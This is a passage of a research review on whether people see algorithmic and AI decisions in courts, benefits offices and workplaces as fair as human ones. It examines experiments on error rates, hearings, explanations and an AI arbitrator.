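*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) tested this with a conjoint experiment on about 9,000 Americans. Some respondents chose between decision makers who release or jail defendants before trial, and others chose between decision makers who grant or refuse loans. Each decision maker's profile listed three error rates. In the pretrial version, these were the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the percentages of white and of minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. Some respondents compared two humans, some compared two algorithms, and some compared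 a human with an algorithm.

In the pretrial version, an extra percentage point of crime lowered the chance that respondents chose a decision maker by 1.1 points. An extra point of wrongful jailing lowered it by 0.8 points for minority defendants and 0.6 for white ones. Bansak and Paulson defined unfairness as the difference between the two groups' wrongful jailing rates, and each point of difference lowered the chance by only 0.2 points. Respondents valued closing a 20-point racial difference about as much as cutting both rates by three points. They weighed these figures much the same way for human and algorithmic decision makers.

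When the error rates were equal, respondents still preferred humans on average, though their preferences varied considerably. Expected mistakes therefore cannot fully explain the preference, at least among people who believed the figures. Better performance helps an algorithm, so people could still choose one that makes far fewer errors than a human. *Descriptive Statistics* reports a similar pattern, with averages of −0.53 when AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed equally well and −0.11 when it performed better, though the last figure is not distinguishable from zero. But preferring a decision maker is different from finding its procedure fair, and someone might choose the more accurate system while still resenting how it treats people.

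### Who is judging

In a 2020 policing experiment described by Starke and colleagues, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser found that Black respondents rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones, but only when they felt that their group lacked representation among the human decision-makers.

Anna Fine and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,800 Americans about judges who used no AI, used it as a supplement or relied on it entirely. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of evidence for the Nuffield Foundation, reports that perceived legitimacy and procedural justice were highest without AI and fell most sharply when judges relied on it entirely. Black participants gave somewhat higher ratings overall than white and Hispanic participants. Fine and colleagues suggest that some groups may think AI corrects human bias. That is plausible, but higher overall ratings do not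 show that Black participants' ratings fell less when judges used AI.

Most findings on political outlook concern how an algorithm should work, not whether a human should decide instead. Starke and colleagues cite two studies in which American conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept algorithms that use race or gender as inputs. Bansak and Paulson found that Democrats cared more than others about minority defendants being wrongly jailed relative to white ones, but that people of both parties ranked the error rates in roughly the same order.

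The evidence on how trust in courts affects these judgments is indirect. Jonas Ludwig and colleagues (2024) told people about unequal sentencing in Germany. This raised acceptance of AI in sentencing decisions among 298 members of the public, but not among 267 Bavarian judges, who already knew about the disparities. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions may therefore partly reflect how well people think human courts work. But the experiment changed what people knew about one failing, and long-standing distrust of courts may have a different effect. For example, someone who distrusts the courts may also distrust any software the courts buy.

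### Kenya, Britain and the Western samples

Brian Flanagan and colleagues (2025) ran a nationally representative experiment in Kenya with 2,246 people. In one case, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall that bans them, to stop a violent attack. The court reaches its verdict "guided by legal research performed by" either a legal researcher or a "special computer program" (wording reproduced in *Kenya Survey*, a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy). Participants rated the decision's legitimacy on a five-point scale. Across four such cases, the source of the research made no overall difference, though there was a small bias against the program in one case. If half the sample read about each source, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations, so it should have detected a gap of the usual size.

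British respondents were less likely to see a tribunal process as fair when AI assisted the judge. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) described a benefits tribunal to 1,186 people and told some of them that AI would summarise the case papers for the judge. Sargeant reports that 57.9% agreed that the ordinary process ensured fairness, but only 21.7% agreed when AI prepared the summary. In a second experiment, where AI summarised the hearing, agreement fell by less, from 23.3% to 14.5%.

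Sargeant suggests that trust in institutions or the framing of the experiments could explain the contrast. Framing deserves some weight because the participants judged different things. The Kenyan participants read half a sentence about the program and then answered a question about the verdict. The British participants judged the process itself, and the change they were judging was the use of AI. Many of them saw the summaries as a shortcut that threatened people's voice and dignity, a worry that a passing reference to a "special computer program" might not raise. Neither experiment let AI decide a case, so the Kenyan result does not show that Kenyans would accept an AI judge.

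Generalising from Western samples is risky. In the 2021 preprint, 23 of the 39 studies came from the United States. The wider literature on attitudes to AI is more geographically varied. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) found that 28.3% of 251 studies covered the United States, 8.4% China and 5.6% India. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion to AI in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The usual samples may therefore overstate the gap for much of the world, although the Japanese findings show that people outside the West can also prefer human adjudicators.

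Recruiting online also skews the samples within each country. People who take paid online surveys are used to computers, so the samples leave out many of the people who would find an automated benefits office hardest to deal with. The German panel reduced this problem by lending computers to some members who had none.

### Onlookers and decision subjects

Lee wrote about "Chris" and "Alex" because people answer more frankly about others than about themselves. Her participants, like most people in these studies, were onlookers. A decision subject, the person the decision is about, may answer differently.

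The person subject to a decision has something to gain or lose from it. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020), whose experiment Starke and colleagues summarise, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect appeared among less educated participants, while more educated participants gave about the same ratings either way.

Self-interest changes the human–AI fairness gap only if it affects ratings of humans and AI by different amounts. *When AI is Fairer Than Humans* (2025), a set of three experiments with 1,880 Americans, found that self-interest biases ratings of AI less than ratings of humans. As an invented example, suppose that people rate a human's decision at 5.5 when it helps them and 3.5 when it hurts them, and an AI's at 5.0 and 4.0. The AI is then rated half a point lower than the human when the decision helps and half a point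 higher when it hurts. An average over all outcomes could therefore mislead about the unwelcome decisions that matter most for acceptance. Lee found the largest gaps in her vignettes on shortlisting and evaluation, but these didn't tell readers the outcome. In the shortlisting vignette, Alex applied for a job, and the story ended before anyone was shortlisted.

Subjects and onlookers also know different things. An onlooker judges a policy for everyone it will affect. The woman refused help with her rent knows whether the letter mentioned her back wages, but not how the system treated her neighbours, so bias can be hard for her to see. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), people received decisions from an AI model that treated two groups either equally or unequally. The model's bias reliably affected how fair they thought it was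 in only one of the two versions of the experiment.

People may also judge a procedure differently before and after a decision. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2022) had laboratory participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, yet participants viewed human decisions more favourably. Tyler and colleagues found a similar reversal with human procedures, so people surveyed about what they would choose may support an AI system that they would later dislike.

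### What people picture when they read "an algorithm"

The researchers described very simple systems. Lee's was a set of rules, the German participants read about a program that "determines automatically" who gets support, and the Kenyan participants read about a computer program that did research. None of these systems could ask a question or take in an answer. Ratings of them still show what people expect of automated decisions, which a government needs to know before it announces such a system. But we can't tell from them how the woman in the rent case would feel after explaining her payslip to a system that replied sensibly.

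People's opinions of an AI tool can change quickly once they use it. Margaret Hagan (2024) asked 15 American adults to get help with a fictional eviction notice from Google's chatbot Bard. Sargeant reports that their average trust in the tool rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, although some of its answers were wrong and they did not notice. The sample was tiny, and the chatbot was there to help the tenant, whereas a tribunal must be impartial. In a master's thesis, Jung found no overall difference in perceived procedural fairness between a human and an algorithm, but participants with more experience of ChatGPT rated the algorithm as fairer. They may have liked AI before they started using it.

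Zehnle and colleagues come closest to comparing reactions over time. In their output, the average reaction to AI was −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. Judgements of competence and performance moved from −0.31 to about zero, while emotional reactions improved but remained negative (−0.60 to −0.17). Most of the improvement must have come before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, or from changes in what researchers studied, because the newest studies date from 2023. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons in their output give this limited support. The gap was no smaller in field settings (−0.25) than elsewhere (−0.21), and the smaller gaps for real incentives and observed behaviour could be due to chance.

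Recent studies give little sign that the gap has closed for courts. The British and American surveys that found clear drops in perceived fairness both came out in 2025. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 study, in which a representative German sample assessed 71 possible uses of AI and saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit.

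## Does a chance to be heard help when an AI decides?

People rate an AI's decision as fairer when the person it concerns had a hearing first. A hearing probably improves ratings less when the decision-maker is an AI than when it is a human, and people still rate the AI's decision as less fair when both offer one. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that Chen and colleagues ran in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a conversational AI.

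### The robot court experiments

In September 2020 the team recruited 1,710 Americans, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one of three stories about John Smith, who lost his case in all of them. In the first, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, and the arbitrator had to decide whether the lens had a smudge and whether it discoloured his photos. In the second, police had found four pounds of marijuana in his car and he asked for bail. The decision depended on the risk that he would flee or commit another offence. In the third, a bank teller had died of a heart attack while he was robbing her. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter and asked for a lighter punishment, but got the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

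The decision-maker was either an experienced human or an algorithm built with "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques", and participants read that it was highly competent in both cases. The researchers also varied at random whether John had a hearing. At the algorithm's hearing on the camera, he made his case by "speaking to a computer that transcribes his speech for consideration by the algorithm", which participants were told allowed it to assess his credibility and emotions. Many people in 2020 would have doubted that a machine could do this, so the wording gave the AI hearing a better chance of working than it might have had in real life.

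The version without a hearing may also have made the difference look larger. Participants read that hearings sometimes take place but that John did not get one, and they read what he could have done there. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people mind being denied a say most when they expect one. People might mind the lack of a hearing less at an office that has never held them.

The third feature was interpretability. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have happened if the facts had been different. The reasoning behind the other decisions was just as rigorous but too complex to describe simply. Interpretability is different from giving John reasons for his own result.

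Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, using an algorithm lowered the rating by 0.466 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.297 and interpretability by 0.305. The human–AI fairness gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. Chen and colleagues found it striking that the gap did not differ significantly between a dispute over a lens and a ten-year prison sentence. But the estimate that the gap was 0.20 points larger for sentencing than for the refund had a standard error of 0.23, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.65. The experiment was too small to contradict the evidence that the kind of decision matters.

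A second experiment, in March 2021, recruited 5,086 people and used only the bail story. The algorithm lowered fairness ratings by 0.578 points, a hearing raised them by 0.287 and interpretability raised them by 0.295. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 (calculated from the published standard errors), so the hearing raised them by about 0.16 standard deviations, close to the gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the roadside police trials. The hearing's true effect may be somewhat larger, because about one participant in five misremembered whether John got a hearing.

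### Matching a human who offers less

The three effects in the second experiment add up to almost zero (−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = 0.004). An AI that holds a hearing and makes interpretable decisions should therefore score about the same as a human who does neither, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. They use this result as their main example of algorithmic offsetting.

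The table shows approximate average ratings for each version of the bail story, calculated from the published regression coefficients assuming that the effects of the two features add together.

| Procedure | Human | AI | Human–AI fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4.4 | 3.9 | −0.5 |
| Interpretable only | 4.8 | 4.2 | −0.6 |
| Hearing only | 4.8 | 4.2 | −0.6 |
| Both features | 5.1 | 4.4 | −0.7 |

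An AI with both features scores 4.4, the same as a human with neither. An AI with only a hearing scores 4.2, so a hearing alone does not offset the use of AI. The AI scores lower than the human in every row, and the gap is no smaller when both offer the same features.

An AI that questions every applicant and decides by a clear rule might seem no less fair than a housing office that decides from paper forms and sends out refusals nobody can understand. Chen and colleagues point out that hearings before an AI may also cost less than those before a person. But if the office already telephones applicants, as in the case of the woman with the back wages, replacing the official with an equally attentive AI would probably make the process seem less fair.

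### Is a hearing worth as much before an AI?

Chen and colleagues conclude that a hearing does not raise the perceived fairness of human proceedings more than that of AI proceedings. They base this on the interaction effect, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. The estimates are less reassuring than that conclusion suggests:

| Experiment | Gain with a human | Gain with an AI | Interaction effect (standard error) |
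|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, three stories | 0.471 | 0.134 | −0.337 (0.193) |
| 2021, bail only | 0.355 | 0.226 | −0.129 (0.100) |

In both experiments, a hearing helped less when the AI decided than when a human did. In the first, the gain under the AI was too small to distinguish from zero. The second experiment was much larger, but the standard error of the difference between the two gains was 0.100, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true value was about 0.28 or more. The gain under a human was 0.355, so the gain under the AI would have had to be roughly four-fifths smaller for the experiment to detect the difference reliably.

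Pooling the two experiments gives a more precise answer. The following calculation is not in the paper. It weights each estimate b by the inverse of its squared standard error s:

pooled interaction = (b₁/s₁² + b₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²) = −0.17

The difference between the AI and human effects has a standard error of 0.09 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to almost zero (p of about 0.05). Pooled in the same way, a hearing adds 0.38 points when a human decides and 0.21 when an AI decides. The AI effect is clearly above zero, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.33.

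So a hearing before an AI does help, and the best estimate is a little over half as much as one before a human. The data are compatible with anything from about a fifth as much to just as much. There is some reason to favor the upper part of that range, because the team ran the second experiment partly to follow up a hint in the first that a hearing helps less before an AI, and results that prompt a follow-up tend to be exaggerated. In the second experiment alone, the figure is nearly two-thirds.

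Interpretability helped the AI more than the human in the first experiment (an interaction of 0.243) and slightly less in the second (−0.081), and the pooled interaction is −0.01. The relational account would predict that interpretability and a hearing give different results, because a hearing needs someone to listen, whereas a flowchart is equally clear whoever follows it. But the pooled interactions for the two features do not differ significantly, so this contrast could be due to chance.

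### Why the AI scored lower

Participants also judged how accurate the decision-maker was, whether it had considered all the facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to put his case. Chen and colleagues used a mediation analysis, as Posch did for the Scottish trial, to estimate how much of the fairness gap each of these beliefs accounts for.

| Belief | Share of the gap that passes through it |
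|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Voice | 2.0% |

The team infers that people rate AI lower mainly because they doubt the quality of its decisions, rather than because it cannot listen. If so, the gap should narrow as AI systems are shown to make good decisions, and current systems are far more capable than any that participants could have known in 2021. But even on these estimates, about 70% of the gap would remain if people thought the AI was as accurate as the judge. Bansak and Paulson likewise found that people preferred human decision-makers when the error rates were equal.

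The small share for voice means that people thought John had about as much chance to put his case before the algorithm as before the judge. This is to be expected, because each story stated whether he had a hearing. Voice still matters, since the hearing itself had a clear effect.

The analysis also depends on strong assumptions. Like Posch's, it assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both beliefs and fairness ratings, though Chen and colleagues did adjust for trust in legal authorities. They acknowledge that this assumption is strong and that no data can verify it. The analysis also assumes that if a belief matters more for one kind of decision-maker than for the other, the difference is the same for everyone.

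Participants rated fairness before they answered questions about thoroughness, understanding, accuracy and voice, which makes it harder to accept that those perceptions explain the fairness ratings. Someone who disliked the idea of a robot judge might have given a low fairness rating and then justified it by saying the judge was likely to make errors. The analysis would count that as an effect of accuracy on fairness, when the influence ran the other way. A better test would vary what people know about an AI's accuracy and measure how much the fairness gap shrinks.

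### Changing the result

A hearing gives people process control but leaves the decision to someone else. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested whether letting people change the result helps, using an algorithm that made real but small decisions. In a laboratory, 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven had to share snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they could keep. Everyone entered how much they wanted each item, and Spliddit, a website that uses mathematical rules for fair division, then allocated the items.

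Participants rated the fairness of the result three times. They did so first when they saw the allocation, again after an explanation of the rules and a table of everyone's preferences, and finally after they had tried out other allocations and discussed with their group whether to change the result. These averages combine the paper's separate figures for people who were initially satisfied and dissatisfied:

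| Stage | Fairness of own share (1–7) | Fairness of group's result (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation only | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.00 | 5.92 |

The explanation reassured some people, who discovered that a neighbour had wanted the items they would have hated to receive, but it annoyed others, who learned that they had done worse than everyone else. The chance to change the allocation raised both ratings by much more, yet only 22% of the groups made any change. Several participants said that trying out alternatives had convinced them there was no better way to divide the items.

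That suggests control also helps people by showing them how hard it is to improve a decision, apart from any influence it gives them over the result or any respect it signals. A housing office could let applicants enter different figures into its system and see the results. The woman in the rent case would learn that she qualifies without the back wages, so she would at least know what to argue about.

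However, the study does not isolate the effect of control. Every group went through the stages in the same order, with no comparison group, so ratings might have risen because people had longer to get used to the result. The last stage also included a conversation among participants, and many of them credited that conversation. One said the process began to feel fairer because "there's people behind the words". Participants rated the fairness of the allocation, not of the procedure. They were also equals dividing up snacks, who can safely be given the final say, but a benefits office can't let applicants set their own awards.

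### Feeling heard and losing anyway

Conversational AI lets researchers test what happens when people actually talk to a machine. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 Americans on three workplace policies: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic applicants. About half first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI based on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The AI asked about their lives and views and followed up on their answers.

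Everyone later voted on the three proposals. About half also saw a display that placed interviewees on a scale by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support each proposal. They could click on a person to read about that person's experiences and listen to clips from the interview. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. The researchers had fixed this outcome in advance to study how people react to losing.

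People who had the interview felt more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but the interview did not significantly raise their trust in the decision or their stated willingness to abide by it. The display raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations. It also seemed to raise willingness to abide by the decision, by 0.34 standard deviations, but that result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). On these figures, learning why other people disagreed increased acceptance more than talking to an AI about oneself.

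The evidence on the interview is weaker than the evidence on the display. The interviewees had completed a long conversation and returned a week later, while the other participants were recruited separately, so the two sets may have differed from the start. Each of the four groups had fewer than 50 members, too few to detect a gain as small as the one in the roadside trials. The study suggests that talking to an AI can make people feel heard, but it had no human interviewer for comparison, so it can't show whether a human would have done better. The AI also didn't decide anything, since participants believed they had lost a vote.

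The display also did less for people who had been interviewed, raising their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 among those who had not been. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had invested more in the process and so took losing harder. In follow-up conversations, one interviewee reported feeling heard, while another would have felt heard only after winning. A third wanted to know how the answers had affected the result, though they had no effect on it.

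This fits Avery and Quiñones's finding that speaking up can backfire when people see little chance of influencing the decision. People who make the effort to speak expect someone to take notice. AI makes the problem more likely, because an agency can use it to interview every applicant for almost nothing without letting the interviews affect its decisions. Chen and colleagues worry about "extensive hearings that do nothing to change the outcome", which an agency might use to make a process look fairer than it is.

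Suppose the woman in the rent case spends twenty minutes telling a polite system about her back wages and then gets a refusal that does not mention them. Based on research on human procedures, she may well be angrier than if nobody had asked. To test this for AI, researchers would need to randomly vary whether the system's decision visibly responds to what people have said.

### Who will speak up to a machine?

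A chance to be heard doesn't help people who are afraid to speak. A tenant may not want to complain to the official who controls her benefit, and an employee may not want to criticize a plan to the manager who made it. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues ran three experiments in China, with 186, 198 and 453 participants, to test whether people would be more open with an AI. Voice here has the wider meaning common in management research, which includes raising suggestions and concerns about work as well as defending one's own case.

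Participants imagined working for either a human manager or an AI system that controlled their tasks, appraisals and pay. The boss then asked for their opinions. In the first experiment, people rated their willingness to speak up at 7.13 out of 9 with the AI and 6.70 with the human. The third experiment found a similar difference (7.26 against 6.96). Participants there also expected the AI to treat them more fairly (7.53 against 7.05) and felt safer being frank with it (7.11 against 6.59).

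These participants rated the AI as fairer than the human, contrary to the usual pattern. One reason may be that the stories gave them something to fear from a human. Wang, Sun and colleagues argue that a manager may take advice as a challenge to their authority, while an algorithm cannot lose face. The AI's lack of feelings, which the relational account treats as a weakness, would then be an advantage. Another reason may be that participants in the first experiment read that Leaoid was highly capable at reasoning and conversation, while the only qualification given for the human manager was three years' experience.

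The second experiment suggests that this depends on the problem. People were more willing to speak up to the AI about a badly divided workload (7.15 against 6.26), but there was no significant difference when the problem was a quarrel between colleagues (6.96 against 6.63). The difference between the two problems was significant only after the researchers adjusted for several other factors, including how well people thought the boss would handle their suggestions. Without those adjustments, it could easily be due to chance.

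All three experiments asked people what they would do in an imaginary job. Real employees might wonder who else could read what they told the system. Still, the results suggest that some people might say more to an AI than to a person. Studies such as those of Chen and colleagues miss this possible benefit of an AI hearing because, in their stories, John speaks whether the listener is a person or an AI.

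### An AI arbitrator in use

The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that administers disputes in the United States, already has a procedure that resembles a hearing before an AI. In autumn 2025 it launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction cases, trained on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The AI arbitrator takes only two-party disputes that can be settled on documents. This excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is credible, which is what Chen and colleagues' imaginary algorithm judged.

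The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the system summarises their claims. Each side can check the summary before the case goes to a human arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* adds that the parties do not see the AI's draft award. They can therefore confirm that the system has registered their case, but they cannot see how it weighed what they said.

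Even so, the check shows parties what has been recorded before the decision is made, which human hearings often do not. A judge may listen and still miss the point, and the loser may find out only from the judgment, if at all. If the housing system replied, "You say that $900 of last month's income was back wages; is that right?", the applicant would know that this fact was on the record. The check could also reduce real errors, which matters on the instrumental account. None of the experiments described here tested whether such a check makes a decision seem fairer.

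There seem to be no published figures on how parties, particularly the losing ones, have reacted to these awards. The nearest evidence is a survey of arbitration professionals. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), published by the American Arbitration Association with the legal research company Jus Mundi, reports that those who regularly use AI trust it more than those who do not. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so experience may not be the cause. A lawyer who finds an AI tool helpful is also in a different position from a builder who has just lost a claim because of one.

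Figures from the parties would also need careful reading. The law firm Akin Gump explains in *International Arbitration* that both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator, and that the case otherwise goes to a human. Everyone whose case the AI handles has therefore chosen it, and the disputes are of low value. These parties should be more willing than most people to accept the result, and much more willing than someone whose city automated its rent decisions without asking her.

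## Do explanations make AI decisions more acceptable?

People rate an automated refusal as fairer when it comes with reasons, especially reasons about the individual case. In the largest experiment, such reasons raised fairness ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones and closed about two-thirds of the gap between them. General information about how a system works has smaller and less consistent effects. Most of these studies measured ratings of fairness or trust, so they show little about what people do after a refusal.

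### Kinds of reason

A public agency can give reasons for one decision, or it can disclose how its system works, for example by publishing the code. In the rent case, a letter comparing the woman's income with the limit gives her reasons for the refusal. A web page about the city's software would explain how it handles applications in general, but not why it rejected hers.

Reasons for a single decision also differ in how much they reveal. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared four kinds with a bare refusal. One of their cases concerns a mother who works mostly from home and applies to three bilingual daycare centres within walking distance. The authority writes that it cannot offer her daughter a place, and then adds one of the following:

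| Kind of reason | What the letter adds |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Placebo | The authority allocates places under the applicable regulations |
| Abstract rule | Allocation depends on capacity at the chosen centres, so that children get care near home from the date requested |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away |
| Causal | The rule, and that the centres she named currently have no free place |

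A placebo reason has the form of a reason but contains almost no information. An abstract rule gives the criteria without applying them to the case. A causal reason states the fact that led to the result, and a counterfactual reason describes a change that would have led to a different result. Computer scientists often recommend counterfactual reasons for complex models, because an agency can give one without explaining how the model works internally.

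### Three refusals in Germany

Henning and Langenbach recruited 4,250 people in Germany, using quotas to match the population on age, gender and education. Each person read three refusals in random order. One was the daycare case. In the other two, an asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived, and a graduate applied for a master's programme in psychology.

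The human's letter was signed "Meyer". The automated one was unsigned and stated that the decision was made "completely automatically and without human involvement". Although the paper's revised version is titled *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the letter did not mention AI, so participants could have pictured anything from a fixed formula to a current AI model.

They rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason added to the average rating compared with giving no explanation, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

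| Kind of reason | Gain, human | Gain, automated | Interaction effect | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | −0.58 |
| Placebo | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.68 |
| Abstract rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | +0.13 | −0.44 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 | +0.37 | −0.21 |
| Causal | 0.82 | 1.21 | +0.39 | −0.19 |

Without reasons, the automated decision scored 0.577 points lower than the human one. A causal reason raised the human decision's score by 0.822 points and the automated decision's by 0.391 points more than that, narrowing the gap to 0.186. Counterfactual reasons did almost as well. The extra gain for the automated decision was clearly above zero for both kinds of reason, but for placebo reasons and abstract rules it could easily be due to chance. An extra gain for the automated decision is unusual, since a hearing seems to help an AI's decisions less than a human's, and interpretability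 helped both about equally in Chen and colleagues' robot court experiments.

The gap between human and automated decisions very probably did not close completely. With causal reasons alone, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but averaging the causal and counterfactual groups gives a more precise estimate of 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.32.

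The size of the gap also depended on the case. For the university place, it was 0.06 with a causal reason and 0.08 with a counterfactual one. For the daycare place, it was 0.26 and 0.36, both statistically significant. Henning and Langenbach describe the gap as effectively closed for the asylum seeker as well, because it was no longer significant. But at 0.18 and 0.22, it was about as large as the average across all three cases, and a single case gives a much less precise estimate.

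People rated an automated refusal with a causal reason about 0.64 points higher than a human's refusal with no reason. Chen and colleagues found a similar offset from hearings and interpretability combined, but here the reason alone more than made up the difference. The average rating was still about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale, so reasons made the refusals seem less unfair but did not lead most people to see them as fair.

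### Fair procedure or a justified refusal?

The two questions in this experiment barely distinguished procedure from outcome, since answers about the fairness of the decision and the treatment of the applicant had a correlation of 0.88. The extra benefit of a causal reason for automated decisions was 0.44 points on the outcome question and 0.35 on the treatment question. About two-fifths of the original gap remained on the treatment question and under a quarter on the outcome question. This difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, but it gives no sign that reasons worked mainly by making the procedure seem fairer.

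Reasons may have raised the ratings by revealing facts about the case. Readers of the bare letter to the graduate knew only that a student with good grades had been turned down, while readers of the causal letter also learned that she had 8 credits in biological psychology and did not meet the requirement. This gave them good grounds to think the refusal was correct, regardless of how the university had reached it. To separate the effect of knowing these facts from the effect of the university giving reasons, researchers could tell all participants about the missing credits and vary only whether the university's letter mentions them.

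That account could also explain why the automated decisions gained more. People who suspect that programs make mistakes start with more doubts, so a good reason can remove more of them. Another possibility is that readers assume an official has looked at the file but need evidence that a program has. Participants in earlier studies complained that algorithms ignore context. Mentioning the applicant's own circumstances in the letter addresses that complaint, while citing an abstract rule does not and did little to narrow the gap.

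The individual reasons did not have to be very informative to raise ratings. The daycare letter cited a lack of places but did not explain how the authority had chosen among the families who applied. This causal reason still raised ratings by about 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the counterfactual one. The counterfactual may have done worse because it seemed to blame the mother for wanting a daycare centre she could walk to.

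All three refusals followed from clear criteria, and the researchers wrote the letters themselves. Henning and Langenbach leave open whether reasons work as well when a decision requires discretion or depends on a statistical pattern. In the rent case, the city can explain its refusal by comparing the applicant's income with the limit. It would have no such simple fact to cite if it relied on a system that predicts which tenants will fall into arrears.

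### Healthcare workers refused holiday

An earlier experiment found nearly the opposite. In *What to expect from opening up ‘black boxes’?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that a human or an automated agent had turned down their request for holiday. Some got no explanation, while others got one based on equality (roughly, that everyone should get the same) or equity (that people should get what they have earned).

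The researchers measured informational justice, which is how adequately and openly people think someone has explained a decision. Leaving out the explanation lowered ratings of informational justice when a human made the decision, but made no detectable difference when an automated agent did. Participants also thought that the human treated them with more respect and gave them more voice, and that the automated agent was more consistent.

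Schlicker and Langer report in *The Role of XAI in the Comparison of Human and Automated Agents* that the experiment was preregistered and fully randomised, but it was small, with six groups averaging about 35 people. It could reliably detect a difference between the two agents only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations. The extra gain that Henning and Langenbach found for automated decisions was about 0.3 standard deviations.

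Sample size doesn't fully explain the difference, though. In the German experiment, causal reasons raised ratings of automated decisions by about 0.9 standard deviations, an effect Schlicker and colleagues would almost certainly have detected. The abstract rule's effect was just under 0.4, and they would probably have missed one that size. The content of the explanations may therefore matter, since an appeal to equality is closer to a general rule than to an account of why this employee can't have this week off.

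The setting may matter too. Staff expect a manager who turns down their holiday to say why, and may feel slighted if the manager doesn't. They may not expect a reason from scheduling software, and so may accept its decision almost as readily without one. This fits the relational account, because withholding a reason is disrespectful only when it comes from someone who could have given one. A letter from a public authority is impersonal whether a person or an AI writes it, so the difference may be smaller there. The healthcare workers also imagined their own request, while the German participants judged other people's.

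The two experiments differed in all these ways at once, so none of these explanations has direct support. The German result deserves more weight for public decisions because it comes from twenty times as many people and from three realistic official letters. The earlier result is a reason not to assume that the German one applies at work. In a second part of their study, Schlicker and colleagues put participants in the manager's place and let them hand the decision to an automated system. Those who handed over an unpleasant decision often shifted responsibility to the system. Automation can therefore also remove the person who would have had to explain the refusal.

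*Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (2021) found that 200 participants rated an automated decision as fairer than a human one, with the same thorough explanations given for both. The preference was stronger among people who knew more about AI, and those who knew little showed no significant difference. Because everyone got an explanation, the study cannot show that the explanations caused the preference.

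### Reasons with nothing in them

In the German experiment, a reference to "applicable regulations" raised ratings by 0.40 points for human decisions and 0.30 points for automated ones, even though applicants could have assumed that the decision followed regulations. Henning and Langenbach suggest that people may regard a statement that the decision followed rules as a minimum standard of explanation.

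Other experiments suggest that empty explanations work better when they come from people than from machines. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one in which placebo explanations increased trust only when participants thought a human had written them. In another, on the removal of online posts, placebo explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. However, the review also includes studies in which placebo explanations made people trust an AI system more or agree with it more often.

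The German estimates point in the same direction. The gap between human and automated decisions was widest with placebo reasons, though not significantly wider than with no reasons. Replacing the placebo with a causal reason added 0.42 points for a human decision and 0.92 for an automated one. In the university case, individual reasons did no better than the placebo when a human had decided, but clearly better when the decision was automated. People seem more willing to trust that a decision has good reasons, without being shown them, when an official made it than when a program did.

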